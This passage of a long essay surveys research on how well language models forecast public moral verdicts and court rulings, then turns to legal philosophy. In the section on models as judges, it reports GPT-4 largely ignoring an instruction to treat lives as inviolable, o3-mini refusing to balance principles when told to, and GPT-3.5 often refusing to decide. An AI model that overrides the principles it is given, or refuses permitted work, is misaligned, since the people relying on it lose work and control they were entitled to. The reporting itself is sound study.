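| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. This extra training made almost no difference here.

In their reply, Dillion and colleagues object that some of the rewordings make little sense, such as one in which a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. If people can't tell what a sentence describes, their average rating of it is a poor test of any prediction. Participants rated how confusing each act was, and the reworded acts from the earlier study averaged 2.70, while the other sets averaged between 1.44 and 1.58. People also disagreed more about the reworded acts. The models' error was 1.08 points larger on these rewordings than on the originals. After the researchers adjusted for confusion and disagreement,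 the estimated difference fell to 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 1.08. Because that interval includes zero and extends to the full original difference, 30 pairs of sentences are too few to show how much of the failure came from odd wording.

Their stronger evidence comes from 72 new acts. These also changed the meaning of older acts, by varying the harm, the help, the intention or the vulnerability of the person affected, but they described coherent situations. The four models' correlations with people on the new acts ranged from 0.89 to 0.95. GPT-4o-mini was tested in both studies and did well on these acts, though it had failed on the earlier rewordings.

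The two results are compatible. Confusion does not explain why GPT-4o-mini approved equally of freeing the rightly and the wrongly convicted, because both sentences are clear. Schröder and colleagues designed their items to test whether a model overlooks a word that reverses the meaning of a familiar sentence, and the older models did. The new acts test whether a model can judge a new, plainly described situation, and models can do quite well at that. The reply pools GPT-5's errors on the disputed sentences with those of three other models, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 still makes this mistake.

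A forecaster predicting judgments about the nurse should check that the model responds to the detail that matters. If the story reads like the familiar one except that the son is alive and refuses to come, the model's answer should change in a sensible direction.

### Acts that divide people

The averages so far hide disagreement. An average of zero on the scale could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half are outraged and half approve. The forum study by Russo and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares how people and models divide between the verdicts.

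The researchers took their dilemmas from posts on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in the second half of 2024. Each dilemma has 32 human judgments on average, for a total of 51,776. They sorted these dilemmas into five bands of almost equal size by the share of commenters on the majority side, from 50–60% to 90–100%. A forecaster who knew nothing and answered "50%" to every dilemma would be off by about 5 points in the most divided band and by about 15, 25, 35 and 45 points in the others, or about 25 points on average.

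| Source of the predicted share | Average distance from the commenters' share |
|---|---|
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 |
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 |
| "50%" for every dilemma | about 0.25 |
| o1 | 0.23 |
| Panel of all ten models | 0.22 |
| Model with sampled value profiles | 0.08 |

Most of the models did worse than always answering 50%, and the best single model barely beat it. The models matched the commenters well where nearly everyone agreed, but they lost this advantage on the divided dilemmas. Asking the models to imitate a commenter of a given age and gender did not help, and the two versions of this method scored 0.27 and 0.29.

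The last row of the table shows Dynamic Moral Profiling, a correction that Russo and colleagues propose. A classifier extracted 3,783 expressions of values from the reasons that commenters and models gave for their verdicts, and the researchers grouped these into 60 values, such as honesty, care and autonomy. They then estimated how often people appeal to each value when discussing a given topic. Before each run, a program draws a small set of values at random in roughly these proportions, gives each a weight, and prompts the model to judge the dilemma by them. In the nurse's case, one run might give most weight to honesty and the next to compassion, so the verdicts vary between runs. Without this correction, the models drew on a much narrower range of values than people did. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions, compared with 35.2% for people.

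The correction reduced the panel's average distance from 22 points to 8. In the most divided cases, the distance fell from 31 points to 5. A version that used six broad moral categories instead of the 60 values brought no improvement, so the detail of the profiles seems to matter.

The method may look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. First, Russo and colleagues calculated how often each value appears using all the human reasons in the dataset, including those for the dilemmas on which they tested the method. A fairer test would calculate these frequencies from one set of dilemmas and use them to make predictions about another. Second, in the most divided band, a constant prediction of 50% would also be off by about 5 points, so a method can do well there just by making the model less consistent. The 5-point result is surprisingly good, since two separate groups of 32 people from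 the same evenly split crowd would differ by about 10 points by chance. The improvement from 22 to 8 across all bands is harder to explain this way, because a model that had only become more random would have got worse on the dilemmas where people agree.

### Asking for the disagreement

Dillion and colleagues also asked models directly how people's answers would be distributed. As in earlier studies, these estimates were generally closer to the real distributions than the results of repeated sampling (500 runs per question). GPT-5 did best when asked for the percentage of people who would choose each point on the scale, or when those percentages were blended with its estimates of the mean and spread. Qwen-3-32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 acts, and asking it for the mean and standard deviation worked better.

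The models could also predict, to some extent, which acts would divide people. The correlation between the predicted and measured standard deviations was 0.32 for GPT-3.5, 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.53 for GPT-5. Even GPT-5's predictions account for only about 28% of the variation in standard deviation between acts. GPT-5 was much better at predicting which sentences people would find confusing, with a correlation of 0.81. This would be useful for removing unclear questions from a survey before paying for it.

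The models' confidence scores were poor guides to how far off their own ratings were. If a confidence score is useful, errors shrink as confidence rises, giving a strong negative correlation. GPT-5's confidence had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of its error, so the two were almost unrelated. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was +0.20, so its errors tended to be slightly larger when its confidence was higher. GPT-5's confidence was more useful for forecasts of the whole distribution, where higher confidence did go with smaller errors. This may be because its confidence was higher for acts on which people agree, which are easier to forecast.

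Someone who uses a model to forecast public verdicts on 100 new cases has a reasonable chance of learning which ones will split the public, but the model's stated confidence is unlikely to help her identify which of its ratings to discard.

### When the circumstances change

A forecaster should also know how people's answers shift when morally relevant details change. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested this with 302 dilemmas in which a person can break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer added one of three things to a dilemma: an explicit statement of the benefit (it would prevent a greater loss of life), a vivid description of suffering (the hostages' terrified screams), or a personal tie (the hostages are your family). They gave the dilemmas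 to 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, and ran each version 60 times.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by between 5 and 15 percentage points. People moved in the same direction and by similar amounts in a survey of 132 participants on 20 of the dilemmas. But most of the models reacted most strongly to the stated benefit, which had the weakest effect on people:

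| Addition to the story | Average shift among people towards breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Personal tie | 12.2 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Stated benefit | 8.3 points |

A model that agreed with people more often on the unaltered stories was not always better at predicting how changes to a story would shift their answers. When the researchers classed each answer on the unaltered stories as for the rule, against it or ambiguous, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the survey most often, in 65% of cases. OpenHermes, a small model built on Mistral 7B, agreed in only 35%. Yet OpenHermes was better than GPT-4o-mini at predicting which dilemmas would shift people's answers most when the story stated a benefit or described suffering.

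The survey is too small to support much stronger conclusions. Each participant saw one of four versions of each dilemma, so about 33 people answered each version. With so few answers, the measured shift for a single dilemma has a standard error of up to 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Even perfect predictions of the true shifts would match the measured ones only moderately well. The order of the three effects among people could also change in a larger survey.

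In most companies' product lines, newer models kept to the rule more firmly than older ones on the unaltered stories. Sauter and Schirmer chose dilemmas with no obvious answer, so the public is probably divided on them. If it is, a model with firmer verdicts is a worse guide to public opinion, unless the user asks it to forecast that opinion instead of giving its own verdict.

### Which public?

Most of the people in these comparisons are American or write in English. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in six languages. One of its benchmarks, UniMoral, contains verdicts that speakers of each language gave in that language, so translation errors cannot explain the differences between languages. The measure is the weighted F1 score, which combines how often a model's answers are right with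 how many of the correct answers it finds. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the majority.

| Language | Match with native speakers' majority verdicts |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

For comparison with the last figure, a program that gave the same answer to every two-option question would score 0.33 if the correct answers were evenly split. On a benchmark labelled by Chinese annotators, the models did slightly better in English than in Chinese, and best in Russian, so using the annotators' language did not improve the results. The differences were small, and the models did not score above 0.51 in any language.

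Models may know more about moral opinion in India than these figures suggest. The largest model in the study has 70 billion parameters, and the models gave their own verdicts in Hindi rather than estimating what Hindi speakers think. The comparison also uses only the majority's verdict, which is harder to predict when speakers of a language disagree more.

Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B to estimate public opinion in 32 countries. The models estimated each country's average answer to 36 fixed-option questions about family life and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveyed random samples of at least 1,000 adults per country. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama, far below the 0.93 to 0.97 for American ratings of short scenarios. The two results differ in the type of question as well as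 the countries covered, and the scenarios include obvious cruelties and kindnesses, which raise the correlation. But the questions on family life are closer to what a government or a hospital might want to know.

The errors varied considerably by country. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany, and least accurate for Japan, Greece, France, Taiwan and Denmark. Llama was most accurate for a group that included India and South Africa, and did badly for France and Finland. These results complicate the common finding that models predict Western opinion better than opinion elsewhere. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports one such finding from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other cultures. That may well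 hold on average, but it would not have given anyone a reason to distrust GPT-4.1 on Denmark or to prefer Llama for India. A low error can also be luck, if a country's answers happen to be close to a model's default guess.

Individuals were much harder to predict than countries. Llama was given each person's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of residence, but across about 547,000 answers, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with what people actually said.

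### Weak models and weak data

The models may have seen the test material, or even the human answers, during training, a problem known as contamination. The 464 acts in the 2023 paper came from published studies, so the training data may have included both the scenarios and the results. The new acts in the reply are a partial check. Correlations were somewhat lower on them than on the old ones (0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98), but the average error was only 0.08 points larger, a difference that could be due to chance. Contamination therefore seems to explain little of the match on simple scenarios. The family survey offers another check because its organisers released the data in August 2025, after both models' training had ended. But it was the fifth edition of these questions, so the training data probably included earlier answers to similar ones.

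Attempts to prevent contamination can distort a study's results. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every forum post in neutral language, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognised as coming from the forum. The models' judgments of the rewritten posts were then compared with commenters' judgments of the originals. If the rewriting removed a detail that had annoyed the commenters, any resulting disagreement would count as the model's error. The remaining dilemmas may also be unusual, because the filter kept those that least resembled a typical post.

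A model's measured accuracy also depends on who the raters are. Reddit commenters choose to judge strangers online, so a model whose answers differ from theirs might still match those of a random sample of the population. The family survey is the strongest of these sources in this respect because it samples adults at random in each country.

Human raters also disagree about whether a text expresses values such as care, fairness or loyalty, which is a more basic matter than right and wrong. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) analysed labels of this kind from nearly 700 annotators. In the part of the data that came from crowd workers, two annotators agreed on only about 67% to 72% of the labels for any one value. The researchers therefore measured both people and models against an estimated consensus that accounts for each annotator's reliability, rather than treating any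 one person's label as correct. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. Recognising moral language is much easier than forecasting verdicts, but in both tasks a model may look inaccurate because the human label it missed was unreliable.

Other errors are specific to particular models, and some have shrunk. On the 144 American scenarios, the mean squared error fell from 1.92 with GPT-3.5 to 1.37 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.00 with GPT-5. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may overstate the errors of the best current systems on scenarios of this kind. The models have improved less, and less steadily, at predicting disagreement than at predicting average answers. When Dillion and colleagues asked the three models to rate how much people's answers to each scenario would vary, the correlations with the actual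 variation were 0.44 for GPT-3.5, 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.49 for GPT-5.

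## How well can court decisions be predicted?

Court decisions give a forecaster a long record to learn from and a clear outcome to predict. Courts routinely record their verdicts, whereas finding out what the public thinks of an act requires a survey, and the result depends on who takes part. Each ruling has a date, so anyone can check whether a forecast came before it. Only a few people decide each case, and they usually have to give reasons and either follow earlier rulings or explain why those rulings don't apply.

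### Legal verdicts and moral verdicts

A court answers a legal question, and its answer can differ from its members' moral views. Suppose the dying woman's family complains about the nurse, and a professional tribunal has to decide whether her lie was misconduct. One member may think the lie was kind but still find misconduct, because she reads the profession's code as forbidding all deception of patients. Another may read the code as covering only lies about treatment, and so clear the nurse even though he thinks the lie was wrong.

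Some legal rules, however, use words that people also use for moral criticism. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care. Many countries require the parties to a contract to act in good faith. The United States Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishments, and Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits inhuman and degrading treatment. Judges can hardly apply such words without making something close to a moral judgment, but earlier rulings limit their freedom. For example, the European Court of Human Rights has usually held that a long prison sentence is not inhuman treatment, so a judge who privately disagrees will find it hard to rule otherwise.

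Predicting an Article 3 ruling is therefore close to predicting a moral verdict. Most studies of court prediction mix these rulings with others, such as those on filing deadlines, that are not close to moral verdicts.

### Early forecasts

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, tried to predict the court's rulings from text alone. They used 584 cases on three articles of the Convention, chosen so that the court had found a violation in half of them. They removed the ruling from each judgment, counted common words and phrases in the rest, and grouped the phrases into topics. They then trained an algorithm on nine-tenths of the cases to find which words and topics went with a violation, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every case had been used as a test.

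The best combination of features gave the right answer in 79% of cases on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy was 84% for Article 6 (fair trials), 78% for Article 8 (private and family life), and 75% for Article 3. These differences are weak evidence that Article 3, the most morally loaded of the three, is the hardest to predict. Only 80 of the cases concerned Article 6, so chance could explain much of the gap between Articles 6 and 3, and that gap shrinks to 3 points when topics are the only features.

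The even split between outcomes also makes the result look better than it would in practice. Suppose that the algorithm is right about 79% of violations and 79% of non-violations, and that it now faces a set of cases in which the court finds a violation 77% of the time. It will still be right 79% of the time, but so will anyone who always answers "violation" be right 77% of the time. Its forecasts of "no violation" will be little better than a coin toss:

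correct: 0.23 × 0.79 ≈ 0.18

incorrect: 0.77 × 0.21 ≈ 0.16

share correct: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16) ≈ 0.53

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) used a more realistic design in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*. They predicted about 28,000 United States Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015, training their model for each annual term only on earlier terms. The model was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. Its inputs included the subject of the case, the court it came from, the month of the argument, and how often each justice had voted to reverse lower courts, but not the lawyers' arguments.

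This model predicted 70.2% of the outcomes and 71.9% of the individual votes. A simpler rule, which always guesses the more common result of the previous ten terms, gets 67.5% of the outcomes. Katz and his co-authors picked ten terms because that number worked nearly best in hindsight, which gives the simple rule an advantage in this comparison. Even so, the model's gain is under 3 percentage points for outcomes, and most of its success came from how often the court reverses. The model lost its lead over the simple rule in the most recent period, under Chief Justice Roberts.

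### Text written after the decision

Aletras and his co-authors used published judgments because they had no access to the parties' filings. But judges write the account of the facts in a judgment, and the same document has to justify their ruling. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) argue in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that a system tested on such text does not predict anything. A lawyer advising a client cannot give the system the court's statement of the facts, because that statement does not exist until the case is over.

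A review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, some with accuracies of 98% or 99%, found that only 12 of them, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) proposes separate names for the tasks that researchers had been calling prediction. Outcome identification finds the verdict in a text that contains it. Categorisation sorts judgments by outcome using the rest of their text. Forecasting uses only material available before the ruling.

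Court decisions are much harder to predict from text written before the judgment than from the facts as stated in the judgment. Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021) tested both for the European Court of Human Rights. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.92 with facts from final judgments, and 0.64 with the summaries that the court publishes soon after it receives an application. Only one of the text-based forecasting studies in the review exceeded 70% accuracy. It reached 75%, and a similar later study of the same court reached between 65% and 68%.

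Aletras and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. The court, they pointed out, mostly takes its facts from the national courts that heard the case first, and the parties seldom dispute these facts, only their legal significance. This makes deliberate slanting less likely, but judges still choose which facts to include, and they tend to include those that matter to their reasoning. Some of the fall from 0.92 to 0.64 may instead reflect facts that emerged during the proceedings, but either way nobody could have achieved the higher score in advance.

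### Forecasting with current models

Contamination is a problem here too, since a language model may have read the ruling, or news about it, during training. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not help much. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using the Brier score, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Models told to pretend ignorance averaged 0.11 on events from before the end of their training data and 0.24 on later events. Human forecasters scored 0.23 and 0.24 on the same two sets, so the later questions were hardly more difficult.

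A fair test therefore needs cases decided after training ended, but that date is uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events from a few months after its developer's reported cutoff.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model read the facts and the relevant national law, wrote a legal assessment, and answered whether the state had violated Article 10. Three law students rated the assessments against the court's own. The researchers tried three sets of instructions on 22 cases:

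| Instructions | Students' rating of the reasoning (out of 5) | Share of rulings predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the answer only | 3.95 | 0.82 |
| An expert's step-by-step method | 4.45 | 0.77 |
| A method the model derives from the court's official guide | 4.22 | 0.77 |
| No model: always answer "violation" | – | 0.77 |

The best result beats giving the same answer every time by one case. With so few cases, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the study could not have detected a modest ability to forecast. The conditions also favored the model, because the facts came from the judgments, the model received a list of the precedents that the court had cited, and some of the rulings date from before the model's reported cutoff of August 2025. Raina and colleagues asked for a yes or no, so the study did not test whether the model's probabilities would be calibrated.

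The ratings suggest that better legal reasoning does not necessarily lead to better forecasts. The expert's method improved the written assessments but not the accuracy of the predictions. A thorough argument can lead to the conclusion a court should reach, but the court may decide differently.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2025–26 term. All four models came out before the term began, which avoided most of the contamination problem. They predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington found that the conventional measures overstated their success. A high reversal rate is one familiar cause of such overstatement. According to Katz and colleagues, someone who always said "reverse" would have been right 63% of the time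 in the 35 terms before 2016.

The largest recent study, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), covers 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. A language model extracted details such as the type of claim and the status of pending motions from each of the 835,190 filings and orders. A second model then estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record at that point. Its most informative input was a comparison of each case with similar cases that courts had already resolved. The researchers trained the second model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

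The outcome the model rated most probable was correct 61% of the time. Always predicting a loss would have been correct 44% of the time, since plaintiffs lost that share of the cases in the sample. When the model gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95% to 97% of the time. Its very confident forecasts were therefore well calibrated, unlike most of the models' ratings of moral scenarios. All the cases began by 2022, so the training data of the language model that read the filings may have included a few of the outcomes, though ordinary lawsuits attract little coverage.

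Lera and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a forecast by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. A forecast of 92% loss, 5% settlement and 3% win has an entropy of 0.48 bits. A forecast based only on the overall shares of the three outcomes has an entropy of 1.53 bits. By this measure, tort cases (claims for injury and other wrongs) were the most predictable, and business, property and intellectual-property disputes were among the least. More information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for predictable cases but added little for unpredictable ones. After the researchers accounted for the length of the case, forecasts did not become more certain as the record grew, which suggests that the outcomes of some disputes remain open until somebody decides them.

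Settlements also affect which cases courts decide. Lera and colleagues describe a 1984 model by the economists Priest and Klein. Suppose that a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The plaintiff thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, so she expects $60,000 from a trial after costs and won't settle for less. The defendant puts her chance at 40%, so he expects to lose $50,000 including costs and won't pay more than that to settle. The case therefore goes to trial. If he had put her chance at 55%, he would have paid up to $65,000, and they could have settled. In this example, a trial happens when her estimate exceeds his by more than 20 points, which is most likely when the merits are close. Studies of decided cases therefore draw mostly on the harder disputes, and the few dozen cases that a supreme court hears each year are harder still.

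### Is law itself a prediction?

For a client deciding whether to settle, a good forecast of the court's decision may be all that matters about the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law itself this way in his 1897 lecture "The Path of the Law", as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked his audience to consider a bad man who cares nothing for ethics and only wants to avoid prison and damages. This man has no use for theories of justice and wants to know only what a court is likely to do to him. Under Holmes's definition, a lawyer who can tell him this is telling him the law.

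If Holmes was right, a system that forecasts rulings accurately knows the law and has nothing further to understand, whatever inputs it uses. Medvedeva and McBride mention a study of the US Supreme Court that reached up to 79% accuracy with the help of data on the weather and the news. Holmes's bad man would have no reason to object to such data, because he only wants to know what the court will decide.

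In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Holmes had left out the internal point of view, meaning how rules look to the people who accept them. An observer who watches a junction can learn to predict that cars will stop when the light turns red. The observer treats the light as a sign of what drivers will do, while drivers treat it as a reason to stop and to criticise others who don't. A description of only the regular stopping therefore leaves out the rule. Hart also thought that Holmes's bad man poorly represented people subject to the law, many of whom want to do what it requires and are just unsure what that is. They use the law to plan their lives long before any court is involved.

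Hart also argued that officials can make mistakes even when their rulings are final. In a game with an official scorer, a player who says that the ball crossed the line is not predicting the scorer's ruling, and she can say without contradiction that the scorer got it wrong. If the score were by definition whatever the scorer said, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". Courts can make mistakes in the same way, and a lawyer can sensibly write that the highest court misread a statute.

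Holmes could reasonably reply that he was talking to future lawyers about what clients pay for. His definition works quite well as an account of legal advice, but it fails when a judge asks what the law is.

### The judge's problem

If the only judge on a country's highest court took Holmes's definition literally, she would have to predict the court's decision to find out whether the law favours the plaintiff. She could study her past rulings, the lower courts and public opinion, but the answer would still depend on a decision she hasn't made yet.

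A judge cannot use a forecasting system's accuracy to decide which ruling to make. Suppose she always rules for the side the system rates more likely to win. If it gives the plaintiff a 90% chance, she rules for the plaintiff, and if it gives the plaintiff a 10% chance, she rules for the defendant. Either forecast would come true, even though nothing about the case entered into her choice.

The judges on a court of nine cannot all decide by predicting how the others will vote. If each merely tries to join the majority, a unanimous ruling for either side would satisfy everyone, so at least some of them have to vote on other grounds before the rest have anything to predict. A trial judge can sensibly ask whether an appeal court would overturn her, but that question has an answer only because the appeal judges will not also decide by predicting what other judges would do.

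The obvious way for a judge to predict what she would decide after careful reflection is to reflect carefully, and then she is deciding the case. If a machine could make the prediction for her, it would be accurate because it tracked how she weighs reasons. If she then stopped weighing them and simply followed the machine, its predictions would no longer have that basis for accuracy.

A judge can still learn something from a forecast. If a system gives the plaintiff a 95% chance of winning, the case probably resembles many that plaintiffs have won. A judge inclined to rule the other way should ask what makes this case different, because the forecast is evidence that she may have overlooked a precedent. She must still decide whether the earlier rulings were right, and she could not give the forecast as a reason for her decision.

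Dissenting opinions show that predicting a court's decision is separate from judging the case. By the time a judge publishes a dissent, she knows how the court will rule, yet she votes against the majority, and nobody regards her vote as a failed prediction.

Like the Moral Machine regression, the random forest judges nothing itself; it predicts decisions from court codes and reversal rates. But such forecasts depend on people making the judgments, and their accuracy does not show why judges decide as they do. The Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings* reports that Justice Sotomayor took such forecasts as a sign that the court is "way too predictable". Whether that is a criticism depends on why the judges are predictable, since they could be faithfully applying clear rules or always voting with their party.

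### Models in the judge's place

A model can also give its own verdict on a case instead of forecasting the court's. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) tested whether a model's verdicts would respect the law-maker's choices, using 41 moral dilemmas. Most were versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by causing the death of one. Courts and legislators have had to take positions on such cases. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to save themselves. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the government to shoot down a hijacked aircraft, ruling that human dignity forbids weighing lives against one another.

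The experimenters put each dilemma to three OpenAI models between 25 and 100 times and compared the answers with those of human participants. The models were much more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several. The law often departs from popular opinion, so this gap alone does not make the models bad judges. But Engel and his co-authors argue that a legislature, not the company that trained the model, should decide when the law departs from popular opinion.

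They therefore told the models which principle to apply: to maximise the number of lives saved, to treat each life as inviolable, or to balance the two. A good judge can apply a principle she disagrees with, and the models did this unevenly:

| Model | Response to the instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Changed its answers readily, but often refused to decide |
| GPT-4 | Largely ignored the instruction to treat lives as inviolable |
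| o3-mini | Followed that instruction, but would not balance the two principles when told to |

All three models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The experiment is still a useful test of what a judicial assistant should do. A court that asked GPT-4 for advice would have received advice that reflected the leaning the model acquired in training, regardless of the law.

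Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether rulings by a later model that applied every legal principle perfectly would be law in the full sense. We accept an operation as surgery whether a person or a robot performs it, as long as it meets the right standards. Avery suggests that law may be different if its authority depends on people deliberating together and on judges personally taking moral responsibility. He also gives evidence that people grant law less authority when a machine has written it. Engel and colleagues likewise cite studies in which people prefer a human judge even when they know the machine is more accurate.

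Such preferences could change as people get used to the technology, so they are weak evidence about the nature of law. The argument from deliberation is more durable, but it is mainly about who should decide. Neither accepting nor rejecting it settles whether a machine can make moral judgments.

Judges have so far described more modest uses of AI. Avery recounts how Lord Justice Birss, an appeal judge in England, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the paragraph into his judgment. He said that he already knew the answer and was about to write the same thing himself. If he had asked which side should win and adopted the reply, he would have handed over the decision itself.

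### Legal limits on predicting judges

Forecasters often do better when they know who is deciding. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) describes research that uses judges' names, voting histories and ideology to predict decisions, and more recent attempts to make language models imitate particular judges. Lera and colleagues' civil-litigation model included the presiding judge's record in similar cases.

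Article 33 of France's justice reform act of 23 March 2019 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The ban accompanied a plan to publish court decisions in bulk, which would have made profiles of individual judges easy to produce. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that such profiles could expose judges to pressure and help litigants shop for a favourable court.

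The act does not forbid all forecasts of rulings. A French version of the civil-litigation model could still use the facts, the type of claim and the outcomes of similar cases, but not the judge's record. The act also hinders research, because the comparisons of judges that help litigants choose a court can also reveal that two judges treat similar defendants very differently.

As Engel and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. Systems meant for similar uses in alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, and the Act's preamble states that a human must make the final decision. A forecasting tool that only lawyers or insurers use is not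 in this category, but it could be if its developer offered it to judges as help in deciding cases.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July has postponed the Act's high-risk duties. For the category that includes courts, the new date is 2 December 2027.

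## Does predicting moral verdicts require sharing the values behind them?

Past verdicts help a forecaster only as far as new cases resemble old ones. When a case raises an issue nobody has judged before, she has to work out how people will judge it, and some philosophers doubt she could do this without seeing things as those people do. If these philosophers are right, a machine with no values of its own might predict verdicts well in familiar cases but fail in unfamiliar ones.

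The nurse's lie to the dying woman is a fairly familiar case, since most people have heard or told a comforting lie. For a strange one, suppose a clinic can move a memory from one person to another, so that the first person loses it. A widower sells a stranger the memory of his wife's last evening. He has not lied, stolen or broken a promise. One could compare the sale with selling her love letters, giving away a coat he can't bear to see, or letting her grave become overgrown, and these comparisons suggest different verdicts.

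### The argument from shapelessness

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), the philosopher John McDowell argued against the idea that a value judgment has two separable parts. On the view he opposes, a word like "cruel" picks out a class of acts by their ordinary features, and the speaker adds disapproval. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* that this view implies people can master such words without evaluating anything. If so, an outsider who felt no disapproval could learn which acts belong to the class and predict what the insiders will call cruel next.

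McDowell doubted that the acts falling under a moral concept always share a pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. Even if we described every cruel act on a long list in neutral terms, there might be no neutral way to group just those acts together. Philosophers call the claim that there is no such pattern "shapelessness."

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples that make the claim attractive. Margaret Little points out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a spinal tap is not, though it also hurts. Simon Kirchin describes a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and if someone has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share the chocolate. Further details could keep reversing the verdict without end.

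From here one can build an argument that forecasters must share the values of the people whose verdicts they forecast:

1. Cruel acts, or kind ones, have nothing in common that is visible in neutral terms.
2. To apply a word to new kinds of act as its users do, one has to grasp what the earlier acts had in common.
3. Since only the users' evaluative outlook reveals this, one has to take up that outlook.
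4. To take up an outlook is to share its values.
5. So nobody can reliably predict verdicts on new kinds of act without sharing the values behind them.

McDowell gives some support to the first three premises. In an earlier essay, "Virtue and Reason" (1979), he describes a kind person as having a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and he counts what she learns through it as knowledge. A nurse with this sensitivity notices that one patient wants company and the next wants to be alone, though she could not have learned this from any rule about patients.

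He rejects the premise that taking up an outlook means sharing its values. In the 1981 paper he sees no difficulty in someone predicting a community's use of a term without sharing its admiration for the acts in question. But he finds it implausible that she could do so without even trying to make sense of that admiration. His argument therefore requires a forecaster to understand the values, and the stronger conclusion that a forecaster must share them depends on the premise he rejects.

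McDowell also does not prove shapelessness. He argues that supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, does not guarantee a neutral pattern, although many people assume it does. As Väyrynen observes, this leaves shapelessness possible without showing that it is true.

### Is there a pattern to learn?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern in how moral judgments depend on plain facts. They begin with an example in which we hear that someone broke a promise and conclude that she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she broke it to save a life, and change back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

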